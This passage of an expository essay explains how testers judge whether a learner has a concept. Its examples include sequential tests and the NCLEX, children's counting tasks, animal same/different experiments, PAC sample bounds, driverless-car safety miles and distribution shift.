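| 0 | 11 | 11 |
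| 1 | 13 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 |

Each mistake costs two or three extra right answers, whereas under the tutors' three-in-a-row rule it cancels all the earlier ones.

Six right answers at the start are not enough to pass a learner, because later chances to pass add to the risk of error. A learner at 60 percent gets six in a row just under 5 percent of the time, so passing everyone who started that way would use up nearly all of the 5 percent error the examiner allows. A 60 percent learner who missed an early question could still pass on a lucky run later. Wald's limits hold the total error to about 5 percent however long the test goes on. The NCLEX's confidence rule does not adjust for the repeated chances to pass. The software checks again after every answer from question 85 on, so a candidate just below the standard could pass by luck at any of these checks, and her overall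 chance of doing so can exceed 5 percent.

By Wald's approximations, the test in this example takes an average of about 30 questions for an 80 percent learner and 25 for a 60 percent learner, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 55. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer questions on average under either hypothesis.

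The guarantee doesn't cover learners between the two hypotheses. A learner who gets 70 percent of questions right needs more than 40 questions on average and is almost equally likely to pass or fail. Examiners call this range the indifference zone because they have decided in advance that they don't much mind whether such a learner passes. The NCLEX has no stated indifference zone, but its borderline candidates similarly have the longest exams and the least certain results.

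*The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing* (Eggen, 2008) credits Richard Ferguson with the first basic application of Wald's test to mastery testing, in 1969. Ferguson had to set a maximum length because the test is certain to end eventually but could take too long for pupils. He also assumed that all questions were equally hard. Later versions dropped that assumption by combining Wald's ratio with models in which questions differ in difficulty.

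Eggen compared one of these with a confidence rule like the NCLEX's. He simulated 5,000 people taking an adult-education mathematics test of at most 25 questions. With 5 percent error limits and the widest of three indifference zones, Wald's method used 11.4 questions on average and was right 95.2 percent of the time. The confidence rule used 15.4 and was right 94.6 percent of the time. But with the narrowest zone, Wald's method used 23.2 questions for almost the same accuracy. Its advantage therefore depends on how wide a range of borderline cases the examiner is willing to neglect. Because the simulated people answered exactly as the model assumed, the study measured efficiency but didn't test whether real people fit the model.

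### One ability, measured the same way for everyone

The NCLEX's confidence calculation assumes that nursing ability is a single quantity. O'Neill and Reynolds acknowledge that NCSBN could have measured several abilities, each with its own scale and passing standard, but chose one general ability because that was simpler.

The choice matters for candidates with uneven knowledge. About 10 to 16 percent of the questions are on safety and infection control. Suppose a candidate gets 4 of 12 questions on this subject right and 48 of the other 73, and all the questions are again at the difficulty of the standard. Her total of 52 out of 85 puts her two standard errors above the standard, so she passes. The subject quotas guarantee that the exam includes questions on safety and infection control, but no separate rule requires a candidate to do well on them. Nursing regulators send a breakdown of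 strengths and weaknesses only to candidates who fail.

O'Neill and Reynolds describe a way to check whether one ability is enough to explain candidates' answers. They subtract the model's predicted chance of success from the score on each answer. If there is only one ability, what remains should be random noise. If candidates who do unexpectedly well on one drug question also tend to do unexpectedly well on others, the exam is probably measuring a second ability. Even random noise contains some apparent patterns, so they compare the real answers with simulated ones that follow the model exactly. They applied this method to 89,116 candidates, each of whom had answered only a small part of a pool of nearly 2,000 questions.

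The questions also have to work the same way for everyone, a requirement that psychologists call measurement invariance. For example, a question that uses an American brand name for a drug might be harder for a nurse who trained in Manila, even if she knows the drug under another name. Testers look for such questions by comparing people from different groups who have the same estimated ability. If one group still does worse on a question, that question may be measuring something other than nursing.

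A difference in pass rates isn't evidence of this on its own. In 2025, 86.7 percent of first-time candidates trained in the US passed, compared with 47.3 percent of those trained abroad. The gap could come from unfair questions, differences in training, or both. The question-by-question comparison is more informative, but it can miss a bias that affects every question equally. If unfamiliar American terms made every question half a logit harder for nurses trained abroad, no single question would stand out, and the whole group would look less able. A candidate from that group who was 0.3 logits above the standard would appear to be 0.2 below it. Asking her more questions would increase the software's calculated confidence that she was below the standard.

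### A consistent exam can measure the wrong thing

Reliability is how consistent a test's results are, and validity is whether the test measures what its users want to know. NCSBN estimates that 90 percent of pass-fail decisions in 2025 would stay the same if the candidates immediately took the exam again with different questions. This measures reliability but doesn't establish validity, because an exam on the history of nursing could be just as reliable and still be a poor way to decide who should look after patients.

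More questions improve reliability, but they improve validity only if they are the right kind. Suppose a candidate has noticed that the right option in a written question is usually the one that tells the nurse to assess the patient first. This rival concept could earn her marks throughout the exam. Her ability estimate under the Rasch model would settle on a high value and its standard error would shrink as usual, even though she might not know what to do for a patient who has stopped breathing. Exams built on known misconceptions test for particular wrong rules like this one.

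NCSBN changed the exam in 2023 partly over a concern about its validity. In a presentation on the redesign, Campaign for Action (2023), a US nursing initiative, lists the findings of a 2012 literature review. Half of novice nurses had been involved in nursing errors, 65 percent of errors came from poor clinical decisions, and only 20 percent of employers were satisfied with novices' decision-making. Registered nurses had to pass the NCLEX to hold those jobs, so the figures suggest that a nurse could pass while lacking some of the judgement that employers needed. They don't prove that the exam was at fault, because they include no comparison with experienced nurses or with candidates who failed.

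The new version measures clinical judgement directly, through evolving case studies (NCSBN, 2023). Each candidate gets three, with six questions each, such as which of a patient's symptoms matter and what to do about them. Longer exams also include some stand-alone questions on judgement.

The pass rate for first-time candidates trained in the US then rose from 79.9 percent in 2022 to 88.6 percent in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's new to NCLEX?*. Critics said that the test had become easier and that educators were teaching to it, according to Becker's *NCLEX pass rates dip in 2025*. NCSBN had kept the passing standard at 0.00 logits, but that doesn't answer the critics, because the pass rate would rise whether candidates had become better at treating patients or had only learned the format of a case study. To tell which happened, researchers would have to follow nurses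 into their first jobs and see whether those who did well on the new questions made fewer mistakes.

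## Testing children and animals for concepts

A two-year-old or a pigeon can't explain what a concept means, so psychologists have to judge what they have learned from what they do. In the standard test of whether a child understands counting, the child usually passes by handing over the right number of toys, up to five or six. Some psychologists who study animals use a demanding test of whether an animal understands "same" and "different", in which it has to do as well with pictures it has never seen as with the ones from its training.

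### Asking a child for six bananas

Children in the US can often recite the numbers to about ten soon after they turn two, but at first they don't know what each word means. To find out when they start to understand counting, psychologists use the Give-a-Number task, which Karen Wynn developed into its usual form in the early 1990s. In the version Marchand and Barner used in *How Reliable is the Give-a-Number task?* (2020), the tester asks the child to put a certain number of bananas on a plate for a hungry toy monkey. The tester then asks the child to count them to check, and accepts a corrected answer.

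The tester first asks the child for one banana, then for two. After a right answer she asks for one more, up to six, and after a wrong answer one fewer. A child counts as knowing a number if he gives it correctly at least two times out of three. He must also give it mainly in response to the right word, so a child who always hands over two bananas gets no credit for knowing "two". UCSD's *Give-N*, a computer program for running the task, checks after each answer whether it can assign the child a level, and ends the test as soon as it can.

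Suppose a child gives one, two and three bananas correctly, then grabs seven when the tester asks for four. The tester asks for three again, which the child gets right, and then for four. If the child gives the wrong number again, he can no longer get four right in two out of three tries, so the tester stops and classifies him as a "three-knower".

A child passes the whole test by giving every number from one to six correctly in a row, or by getting both five and six right at least two-thirds of the time. Psychologists call this child a cardinal-principle knower, meaning she understands that the last number in a count is how many things there are. *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* (Carey and Barner, 2019) reports that children usually reach this stage between 3½ and 4.

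Six right answers can be enough because the test assumes a small hypothesis class. Wynn found that some children were "grabbers", who counted out the right number of objects up to three but took a handful for anything larger. Others were "counters", who were about as accurate with large numbers as with small ones. If every child is one or the other, a child who can count out six can also count out nine, so the tester doesn't need to ask for nine. Lucky guesses are also less of a problem than with yes-or-no questions. A grabber who was equally likely to take any number from one to ten would get both five and six right only one time in a hundred.

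But some children may not fit either description. *Thirty Years of the Give-N Task* (Wege, Bourque and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found children who could give five objects but failed at six or seven. Such a child might pass or fail depending on where the tester stops. Of the reviewed studies that set a minimum number for passing, 56 percent required six, 38 percent five and 6 percent four. Only about half of the studies that sorted children into levels penalised a child for giving, say, three objects when asked for four. The same answers could therefore make a child a three-knower in one laboratory and a two-knower in another.

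### Giving the test twice

Marchand and Barner gave 81 children aged 2 to 4 the task twice in one session of about eight minutes, with a short counting task in between. The children had little time to learn anything new, so a reliable test should have put them at the same level both times. It did so for 77 percent. When the researchers used only three groups (children who knew no numbers, those who knew some, and those who passed), 89 percent stayed in the same group.

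Many of these children were far from the borderline, so the overall agreement was higher than the agreement for those who were hard to classify. Of the children who passed at least one of the two tests, 76 percent passed both. The intermediate levels were less reliable, and at one of them the figure was only 18 percent.

Asking more questions didn't make the results more consistent. Marchand and Barner tested another 81 children with a fixed list of 15 requests, three for each of five numbers. This time 73 percent got the same level twice, and again 76 percent of those who passed at least once passed both times. *Kelly Kendro publishes in Cognition* (University of Utah, 2022) summarises a later experiment in which the researchers gave 75 children both versions. The fixed list was slightly stricter, so a child's level depends partly on which procedure the tester chooses.

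### Children who pass but can't add one

A child who understands what "five" and "six" mean should know that putting one more block in a box of five makes six. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) tested 84 children who had met Wynn's criteria in *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?* Many didn't know that each number is one more than the number before it, or which of two numbers was larger, even when they could count to both. They did better with small numbers such as 5 than with larger ones such as 25, even if they could count past 30.

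A common way to test whether a child understands adding one is to tell her that a box has five blocks in it, add another while she watches, and ask whether there are now six or seven. Carey and Barner report that about half of the young children who pass Give-a-Number fail this kind of test. They think children don't understand that every number has a next one until about 5½, a year or two after they pass Give-a-Number. *What counts?*, a study of 136 children aged 3½ to 6, similarly puts an understanding of adding one at 5½ to 6.

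An earlier study seems to contradict this. In *How Counting Represents*, Sarnecka and Carey (2008) tested 73 children aged 2 to 4 and concluded that those who passed Give-a-Number, and only those, understood how counting relates to adding one. But if half the children in a group have the concept and the other half lack it and guess, the group will average 75 percent on a question with two possible answers, which is much better than chance. Carey had proposed that children come to understand counting and adding one in a single insight. In the 2019 paper, she and Barner say that children who pass may at first be following a "blind procedure", and they leave open whether passing marks any new understanding.

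Some psychologists think the add-one question is just harder. Wege, Gilmore and Inglis (2025) explain in *Children's Early Understanding of the Successor Function* that the child has to start at five and say what comes next, and that some children who pass can't reliably continue a count from the middle. A child might know that one more block means the next number but be unable to find that number. This could also explain why children do worse with 25 than with 5.

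Wege, Gilmore and Inglis gave three- and four-year-olds a version of Give-a-Number in which they added objects one at a time and couldn't see the growing set. Most children could give the same numbers in both versions, including children who had not yet passed the ordinary one. The researchers argue that children understand how adding one builds up a number, at least for the numbers they know. The result is good evidence that they don't just recognise what three objects look like. It is weaker evidence about children who can count, because they could pass the new version by saying one word per object and stopping at the word the tester asked for, without working out what happens to a set of five when someone adds to it.

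Carey and Barner describe another experiment whose results are harder to explain as trouble with counting. Children shared 15 sweets equally among three recipients, counted one share, and then had to say how many sweets another recipient had. The answer was the number they had just reached, so they didn't need to count again. Four-year-olds, who were old enough to pass Give-a-Number, failed, while most five-year-olds succeeded. In a different study, where the two sets were lined up with each other, children who had passed Give-a-Number did better than chance. The way the tester asks clearly matters, but some children who pass probably do lack these inferences.

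Children who fail Give-a-Number might also know more than they show, because the task is demanding. Le Corre (2005), in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, checked this by giving two-, three- and four-year-olds both easy and hard counting tasks. With a few exceptions, the children who failed the hard tasks also failed the easy ones.

Whether a child who counts out six bananas has the concept "six" depends partly on what the tester means by having it. The counting is good evidence if it means telling collections of six from other collections, but if it includes knowing that six is one more than five, the tester has to ask about that separately.

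### Same and different

*Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (Katz, Wright and Bodily, 2007) describes experiments on whether rhesus monkeys, capuchin monkeys and pigeons can learn the concept "same". The animal saw two pictures, one above the other, and a white rectangle. If the pictures were the same, it earned a reward by touching or pecking the lower picture. If they were different, it had to choose the rectangle. Each kind made up half the trials, so an animal that guessed would be right 50 percent of the time.

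Training began with 8 pictures, which make 64 pairs, 8 the same and 56 different. A pigeon could get all of these right without a concept of sameness by memorising the 8 matching displays and pecking the rectangle for everything else. With new pictures, this pigeon would peck the rectangle every time and be right on only half the trials.

Once the animals had learned the 8 pictures, the researchers tested them on new ones. Each test mixed 60 new pairs with 540 familiar ones over six sessions. They chose new pictures that didn't look like the training pictures, and used each one only once so that the animals couldn't learn the right response to it during the test. They then doubled the training set repeatedly, up to 128 pictures for the monkeys and 1,024 for the pigeons, and ran a new test at every size except 16.

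The animals met the criterion, which Katz and colleagues call full concept learning, when they did as well on new pictures as on familiar ones. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports the same procedure with these food-storing birds.

| Species | Success with new pictures after training on 8 | Training set at which new pictures were as easy as familiar ones |
|---|---|---|
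| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | None | 128 |
| Pigeons | None | 256 |
| Clark's nutcrackers | Partial | 128, on average |

Katz and colleagues require equal scores on familiar and new pictures because an above-chance score on the new ones can have more than one explanation. An animal that gets 90 percent right with familiar pictures and 70 percent with new ones might be using the concept on half the new trials and guessing on the rest, which would give exactly 70 percent. It might also have no concept and be relying on resemblances between the new pictures and the familiar ones.

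Comparing the two scores also accounts for slips, without the separate estimate that Bayesian knowledge tracing needs. An animal's score on familiar pictures shows how often it errs on material it has already learned. If it has the concept, it should err about as often on new pictures.

However, if the tester treats "no significant difference" as equality, a shorter test is easier to pass. For an animal that is right about 80 percent of the time, the standard error on 60 new pairs is about 5 percentage points, so a real drop of 10 points might not be statistically significant in a single animal. In Wald's test, by contrast, a learner can't pass until there is enough evidence in its favour.

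### More pictures or more practice

Animals that moved on to larger sets also had more practice, which might have explained their success. To check, the researchers kept some pigeons on the original 8 pictures, gave them the same amount of training, and tested them with the same new pictures at the same points. These pigeons never did better than chance with new pictures. A single rhesus monkey that stayed on 8 pictures improved in its second and third tests but fell back to chance in the fourth.

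The pigeons needed more varied examples, and more practice on the same ones didn't help. Katz and colleagues suggest that too much practice on a few pictures may even prevent animals from learning the relation. This is a problem for any rule that requires more practice of the same kind when results are doubtful, because a pigeon can become very accurate on 64 pairs without learning anything that helps with the next picture. A little variety in training also changes what an AI system learns in an experiment known as the coin game.

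Failing with new pictures also doesn't show that a species can't learn the concept. Katz and colleagues think small training sets explain many earlier claims that pigeons couldn't. In a related task, where the animal picks whichever of two pictures matches a sample, pigeons can succeed after training on only three pictures if they have to peck the sample 20 times first. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* reports that under those conditions they do about as well with new items as monkeys do. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that pigeons also tend to be wary of anything unfamiliar, so a bird that has the concept may do badly at first just because the pictures are new.

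### What new pictures leave open

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner, and found that the horse was responding to small movements that questioners made unknowingly.

Testing Hans on new sums wouldn't have revealed that he relied on the questioner's movements, because the questioner made them for new sums too. Pigeons can also rely on unintended cues. Some researchers trained pigeons to tell arrays of 16 identical items from arrays of 16 different ones. When the researchers reduced the arrays to two items, the pigeons did no better than chance or responded "same" to everything. They seem to have learned to judge how varied the whole display was. A pigeon that judges variety could do equally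 well on 16 familiar items and 16 new ones, so the tester has to change the number of items to detect this. Katz and colleagues therefore insist on testing with only two.

Wright designed a more precise test for the matching task. Three pictures (an apple, a duck and grapes) can make 12 different displays, depending on which one is the sample, which is the wrong choice, and which side the right choice is on. He trained pigeons on six of these displays and tested them on the other six and on new pictures. Each thing a pigeon might have learned would produce a different set of results.

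| What the pigeon learned | The six trained displays | The other six displays | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The look of each whole display | Right | Chance | Chance |
| Separate rules, such as "if duck, choose duck" | Right | Right | Chance |
| To choose the match | Right | Right | Right |

The pigeons that pecked the sample 20 times did as well with new pictures as with trained displays. Those that pecked it once or not at all failed even on untrained displays of familiar pictures, so they had memorised whole displays. Many researchers had assumed for decades that pigeons like these used separate if-then rules. Tests with new pictures alone couldn't have settled this, because pigeons that memorise displays and pigeons that use if-then rules would both fail them.

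Resemblance between new and old pictures is harder to rule out. If the animals in the same/different experiments had relied on it, they should have done better with new pictures that looked more like the training ones. Katz and colleagues report little or no relation between the animals' success and people's ratings of how similar the pictures were. Resemblance is therefore an unlikely explanation if monkeys and pigeons see similarity roughly as people do.

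Like the old displays, the new ones were all pairs of still pictures, and each "same" pair showed one picture twice. An animal that had learned "exact copy" would therefore do as well with new pictures as one that had learned "same thing". To distinguish the two concepts, a tester could show two photographs of one apple from different angles and reward the animal for calling them the same. An animal that had scored perfectly on thousands of exact copies might still choose the white rectangle, the response for "different".

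## Guarantees from random examples

Tutoring programs, licensing exams and tests of counting all rely on assumptions about how a learner could be wrong. A tester doesn't need such assumptions if she draws cases at random from those the learner will meet when using the concept. But a learner who passes may still get a small share of cases wrong, and the test will occasionally give the wrong result.

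### 299 checks without a mistake

Suppose a learner gets a share ε (epsilon) of cases wrong, counting each case as often as it turns up in use. The learner has a probability of 1 − ε of answering one random case correctly, and (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> of answering n independent cases correctly. The tester chooses δ (delta), the highest chance she will tolerate of passing a learner this bad. She therefore needs

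$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With ε at 1 percent and δ at 5 percent, n is 299. Learners with higher error rates are even less likely to pass.

| Error rate to rule out | Passes needed for 95% confidence | Passes needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

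At 95 percent confidence, the number of random examples needed is about 3 divided by the error rate. The calculation uses nothing else about the learner, so it works for any kind of mistake and for an infinite number of possible cases. Random testing would be a poor choice for a concept defined on the whole numbers from 1 to 100, because the tester could check all hundred and be certain.

As with the simplified ALEKS rule, the 95 percent is not the probability that a learner who passes is good enough. If a tester gave 299 checks to each of a thousand learners who all had an error rate just over 1 percent, about 50 would pass, even though none of them is good enough.

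A tester who wants to allow one mistake needs 473 checks instead of 299, and she has to choose between the two tests before she starts. As in Wald's test, an extra chance to pass adds to the risk of error. If she extends the test from 299 checks to 473 after seeing one mistake, a learner with a 1 percent error rate passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

### How many examples a learner needs

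The checker's rule applies to a learner who has already settled on a concept. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked how many examples a learner needs to arrive at a good concept. He imagined a world in which one robot can recognise elephants and teaches other robots by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears.

Suppose the robots can detect 20 features, such as a trunk, big ears and tusks, and the correct rule is that an elephant must have some of them. A robot learning the rule starts by requiring all 20. Each time it hears "elephant", it drops any feature the elephant lacks. It never drops a feature that the correct rule requires, because every elephant has those, so it never mistakes anything else for an elephant. It can only err by requiring too many features. For example, if every elephant it has seen had tusks, it will reject an elephant without them.

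Each of the 20 features may be required or not, so there are 2<sup>20</sup> possible rules, or about a million. To test a single rule chosen in advance, 299 elephants would be enough, since a rule that rejects more than 1 percent of elephants has less than a 5 percent chance of fitting them all. But the robot chooses its rule after seeing the elephants, and with a million candidates, a bad one could easily fit by luck.

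A developer has the same problem if she tests 20 versions of a program and keeps one that passes. If each version has a 1 percent error rate and is tested on its own 299 random cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. To keep that chance to 5 percent, she can limit each version's chance of passing to 0.25 percent, which takes 597 cases per version.

Her reasoning uses the union bound, which is the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. It also works for a million candidates. Let |H| be the number of concepts in the hypothesis class, and call a concept bad if its error rate is above ε. A single bad concept fits m random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is no more than e<sup>−εm</sup>. There are at most |H| bad concepts, so

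$$P(\text{some bad concept fits all } m \text{ examples})\ \le\ |H|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

If we require the right-hand side to be no more than δ and take logarithms, we get

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For 2<sup>20</sup> rules, an error rate of 1 percent and a failure probability of 5 percent, this is (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.01, or 1,686 examples. After 1,686 elephants, we can be 95 percent confident that no rule rejecting more than 1 percent of elephants still fits. In *Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications* (2011), Walkinshaw credits this argument to David Haussler.

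A 21st feature would double the number of rules but require only about 69 more examples. The formula includes the number of concepts but not how they are related. For the 101 thresholds on the numbers 1 to 100, it requires 762 random examples, although two well-chosen ones are enough. It also requires 762 for the class of rules that match "37 or more" with at most one exception, because that class also has 101 members.

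Learning theorists call a learner of this kind probably approximately correct, or PAC. "Approximately" means that its error rate is at most ε, and "probably" means that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Valiant required the learner to succeed for any distribution of examples, and to do so in a reasonable computing time. The second requirement can be much harder to meet than the first. For example, a learner might try to predict one bit of the output of a cipher with a 128-bit key. By the formula, 9,172 examples are enough to rule out nearly every bad key, but finding a key that fits the examples could take longer than the age of the universe. Valiant points out that if good ciphers exist, some rules that are easy to apply are not learnable in practice.

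The figure of 1,686 applies only if the learner's concepts all belong to the class, one of them is right, and the learner chooses one that fits every example. A tester who can't confirm these conditions can still give the learner 299 checks, as long as the cases are new, because a learner who had memorised the 1,686 examples would pass a test that reused them. Walkinshaw also describes using one random sample for learning and a second to measure the error rate.

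### Infinitely many rivals

The formula gives no finite number of examples when the hypothesis class is infinite. Wittgenstein's pupil might switch from adding 2 to adding 4 after any number N, so there are infinitely many rival concepts. Yet 299 random examples of "add 2" are enough for him too. Of the rivals that get more than 1 percent of cases wrong, one switches latest, and any example that rules it out also rules out the others. The chance that it remains after 299 random examples is less than 5 percent, so the chance that any of them remains is also less than 5 percent.

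The pupil might still switch to a different rule at some number so large that it hardly ever comes up. Wittgenstein was right that no number of test examples rules out every such pupil, but a teacher who can tolerate a 1 percent error rate can state how many are enough.

For other infinite classes, learning theorists use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no learner with a rule of the form "k or more" says yes to 20 and no to 60. Unbroken ranges have a dimension of 2, and arbitrary subsets of a hundred numbers have a dimension of 100. Walkinshaw gives a bound that uses this dimension in place of the number of concepts:

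$$m\ \ge\ \frac{4\log_2(2/\delta)+8\,\mathrm{VC}(H)\log_2(13/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

For thresholds, with the usual 1 percent error and 5 percent chance of failure, the bound is 10,405 examples. This is far more than thresholds need, because the bound has to hold for every class with the same VC dimension.

E. Mark Gold had proposed a different standard in 1967, called identification in the limit. The learner sees examples one at a time and guesses a concept after each. It succeeds if it eventually guesses a correct concept and never changes its guess again.

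A learner watches someone write out Wittgenstein's series. It guesses "add 2" until it sees a step of 4, and then guesses "add 2 up to that number, then add 4". Whichever of these rules the writer is following, the learner changes its guess at most once and ends up exactly right. But if the writer always adds 2, the learner is right from the start, and neither it nor anyone else who sees only the series can ever know that, because a step of 4 might still come.

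Gold's standard is stricter than Valiant's because the learner must end up with no errors, but it doesn't provide a stopping rule. For some classes of concepts, no learner can meet the standard. Gold proved that no strategy is sure to settle on the right concept if the concept could be any finite set of whole numbers or the set of all whole numbers, and the learner sees only numbers that belong to it.

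### What the tester has to assume

Both the 299 and the 1,686 assume that the tester draws each case independently, from the same distribution that the learner will meet in use. The tester doesn't need to know this distribution, but, as Walkinshaw puts it, "it must not change". Researchers have proved some weaker guarantees that hold even if it does.

Real tests often fail to meet these conditions. Fraser and Walkinshaw (2015), in *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy*, point out that software testers may pick cases by hand to exercise particular parts of the code. Hand-picked cases can be better at finding faults, but 299 of them don't support a claim about the error rate. Similar cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. For example, asking a pupil to spell "receive", "received" and "receiving" is little more than one check.

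Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases, not any particular case or rare group of cases. A learner who has passed 299 checks could still be wrong every time on a kind of case that makes up 1 in 1,000. There is a 74 percent chance that the test included none of them.

Valiant gives a related example of an urn that holds ten types of marble, in any proportions. His formula shows that 2,921 random draws are enough to be 99 percent confident that the types drawn make up at least 99 percent of the marbles. The sample may still miss a rare type.

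Valiant saw this as a strength of his approach. He argued that the teacher and the learner need to agree only on nearly all "natural inputs", and that what they would do with unnatural ones is irrelevant. He suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless. This is reasonable if the natural inputs stay the same. But a robot that learned from African elephants, most of which have tusks, would reject many of the females if someone moved it to India, where female elephants usually have no visible tusks. The move would make those elephants part of its natural inputs.

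### 275 million miles

Driverless cars illustrate what random checks can establish. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is one check and a death is a failure, the zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death for 95 percent confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

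A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are somewhat safer than people takes even more driving, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. Kalra and Paddock estimated that cars with a 20 percent lower death rate would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing an improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's figures in the billions rely on an approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The 275 million figure doesn't use that approximation.

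Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million of Waymo's miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

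These results are strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to measure. Kalra and Paddock's method requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that cars match the human rate. Waymo's cars had crashes with injuries, but Waymo had driven enough miles to estimate their rate and compare it with the human rate.

The record is much less informative about deaths. If there had been none in 271.3 million miles, the confidence level would be 94.8 percent, just short of RAND's target. But Waymo doesn't report a separate rate for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference from human drivers. The national death rate is also a doubtful comparison for taxis in cities. Thomas (2016), responding to the RAND report in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the test miles must have "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human ones.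 Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the cities in its analysis get little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco six days earlier. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Regulators called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

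The safety record doesn't cover these incidents, so they don't contradict it. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes on surface streets, so a car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing doesn't count as a failure. The average also combines very different results. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer in front-to-rear collisions.

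The three cars also show why miles driven by a fleet may not be independent checks. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence of whether the next driver will make it. A million miles driven in one week might therefore provide much less evidence about construction zones than a million miles spread over many different zones.

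The driver being tested also changes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software may have changed since the cars drove many of those miles. Similar construction-zone incidents had led to restrictions and changes in May 2026, yet the cars kept entering active construction zones. Waymo replies that safety researchers often group different versions of a technology together, that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison, and that it evaluates each new release separately. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence of how the service has performed on average. To apply the zero-failure rule to the version now on the road, a tester would need a separate run of miles by that version.

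### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems have to be much more reliable than a car. Aircraft designers often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody can demonstrate such a rate for software by testing alone. By the zero-failure rule, a tester would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand.

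Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear, record how the failure rate falls, and project the trend forward. They found that this still requires far too much testing, because the last faults in such reliable software would appear extremely far apart in time.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write two programs for the same job, so that the system fails only if both do. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. A tester could establish this in about four months with 100 computers running each program. If the two programs fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is better than the target.

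But separate teams may find the same part of the problem difficult and make the same mistake there. If the second program shared the mistake behind even one in a thousand of the first program's failures, the two would fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the target allows. Ruling that out by testing would require running both programs for billions of hours.

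## Guarantees when the cases change after testing

A run of random checks without a mistake limits a learner's error rate only on cases from the same distribution as the checks. Researchers have also proved guarantees that hold after the distribution changes, but these require other assumptions, about how far the distribution moves or what the right concept could be. Some also let the learner abstain on a case rather than risk a wrong answer.

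### When familiar cases become more common

Suppose a tester knows that no case will be more than k times as common in use as it was in testing. The learner's error rate can then grow at most k-fold. If P(x) is a case's share of the testing distribution, Q(x) is its share in use, and E is the set of cases the learner gets wrong, then

$$\text{error in use}=\sum_{x\in E}Q(x)\ \le\ \sum_{x\in E}k\,P(x)=k\times\text{error in testing}$$

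For example, if k is 10, a learner that gets 0.5 percent of cases wrong in testing will get at most 5 percent wrong in use.

The error rate can grow by the full factor, as it did for the learner who held "40 or more" instead of "37 or more." When the range of numbers narrowed from 1–100 to 35–44, each of the ten remaining numbers became ten times as common. All three of the learner's mistakes were among them, so the error rate rose from 3 percent to 30 percent. A tester who expects a shift of this size can set a stricter test. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate in use is at most 1 percent, she has to rule out rates above 0.1 percent in testing, which takes 2,995 checks instead of 299.

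The calculation doesn't cover cases that could never have come up in testing, because their probability in testing was zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. If 2 percent of the scans in use are of this new kind, the tester has to allow for the program getting all of them wrong, so the error limit rises from 5 percent to 7 percent.

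To stop on this basis, a tester has to know k. For a neural network that takes in text or images, k can be very large even when the shift looks small. If 50 independent features each become 20 percent more common, a case with all 50 becomes 1.2<sup>50</sup>, or about 9,100, times as common. The tester could sort the cases into a few broad kinds and compare how common each kind is before and after the change, but this works only if the mix within each kind stays the same. If medical questions become twice as common and also shift from colds to drug doses, the number of mistakes could much more than double.

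### The best joint error

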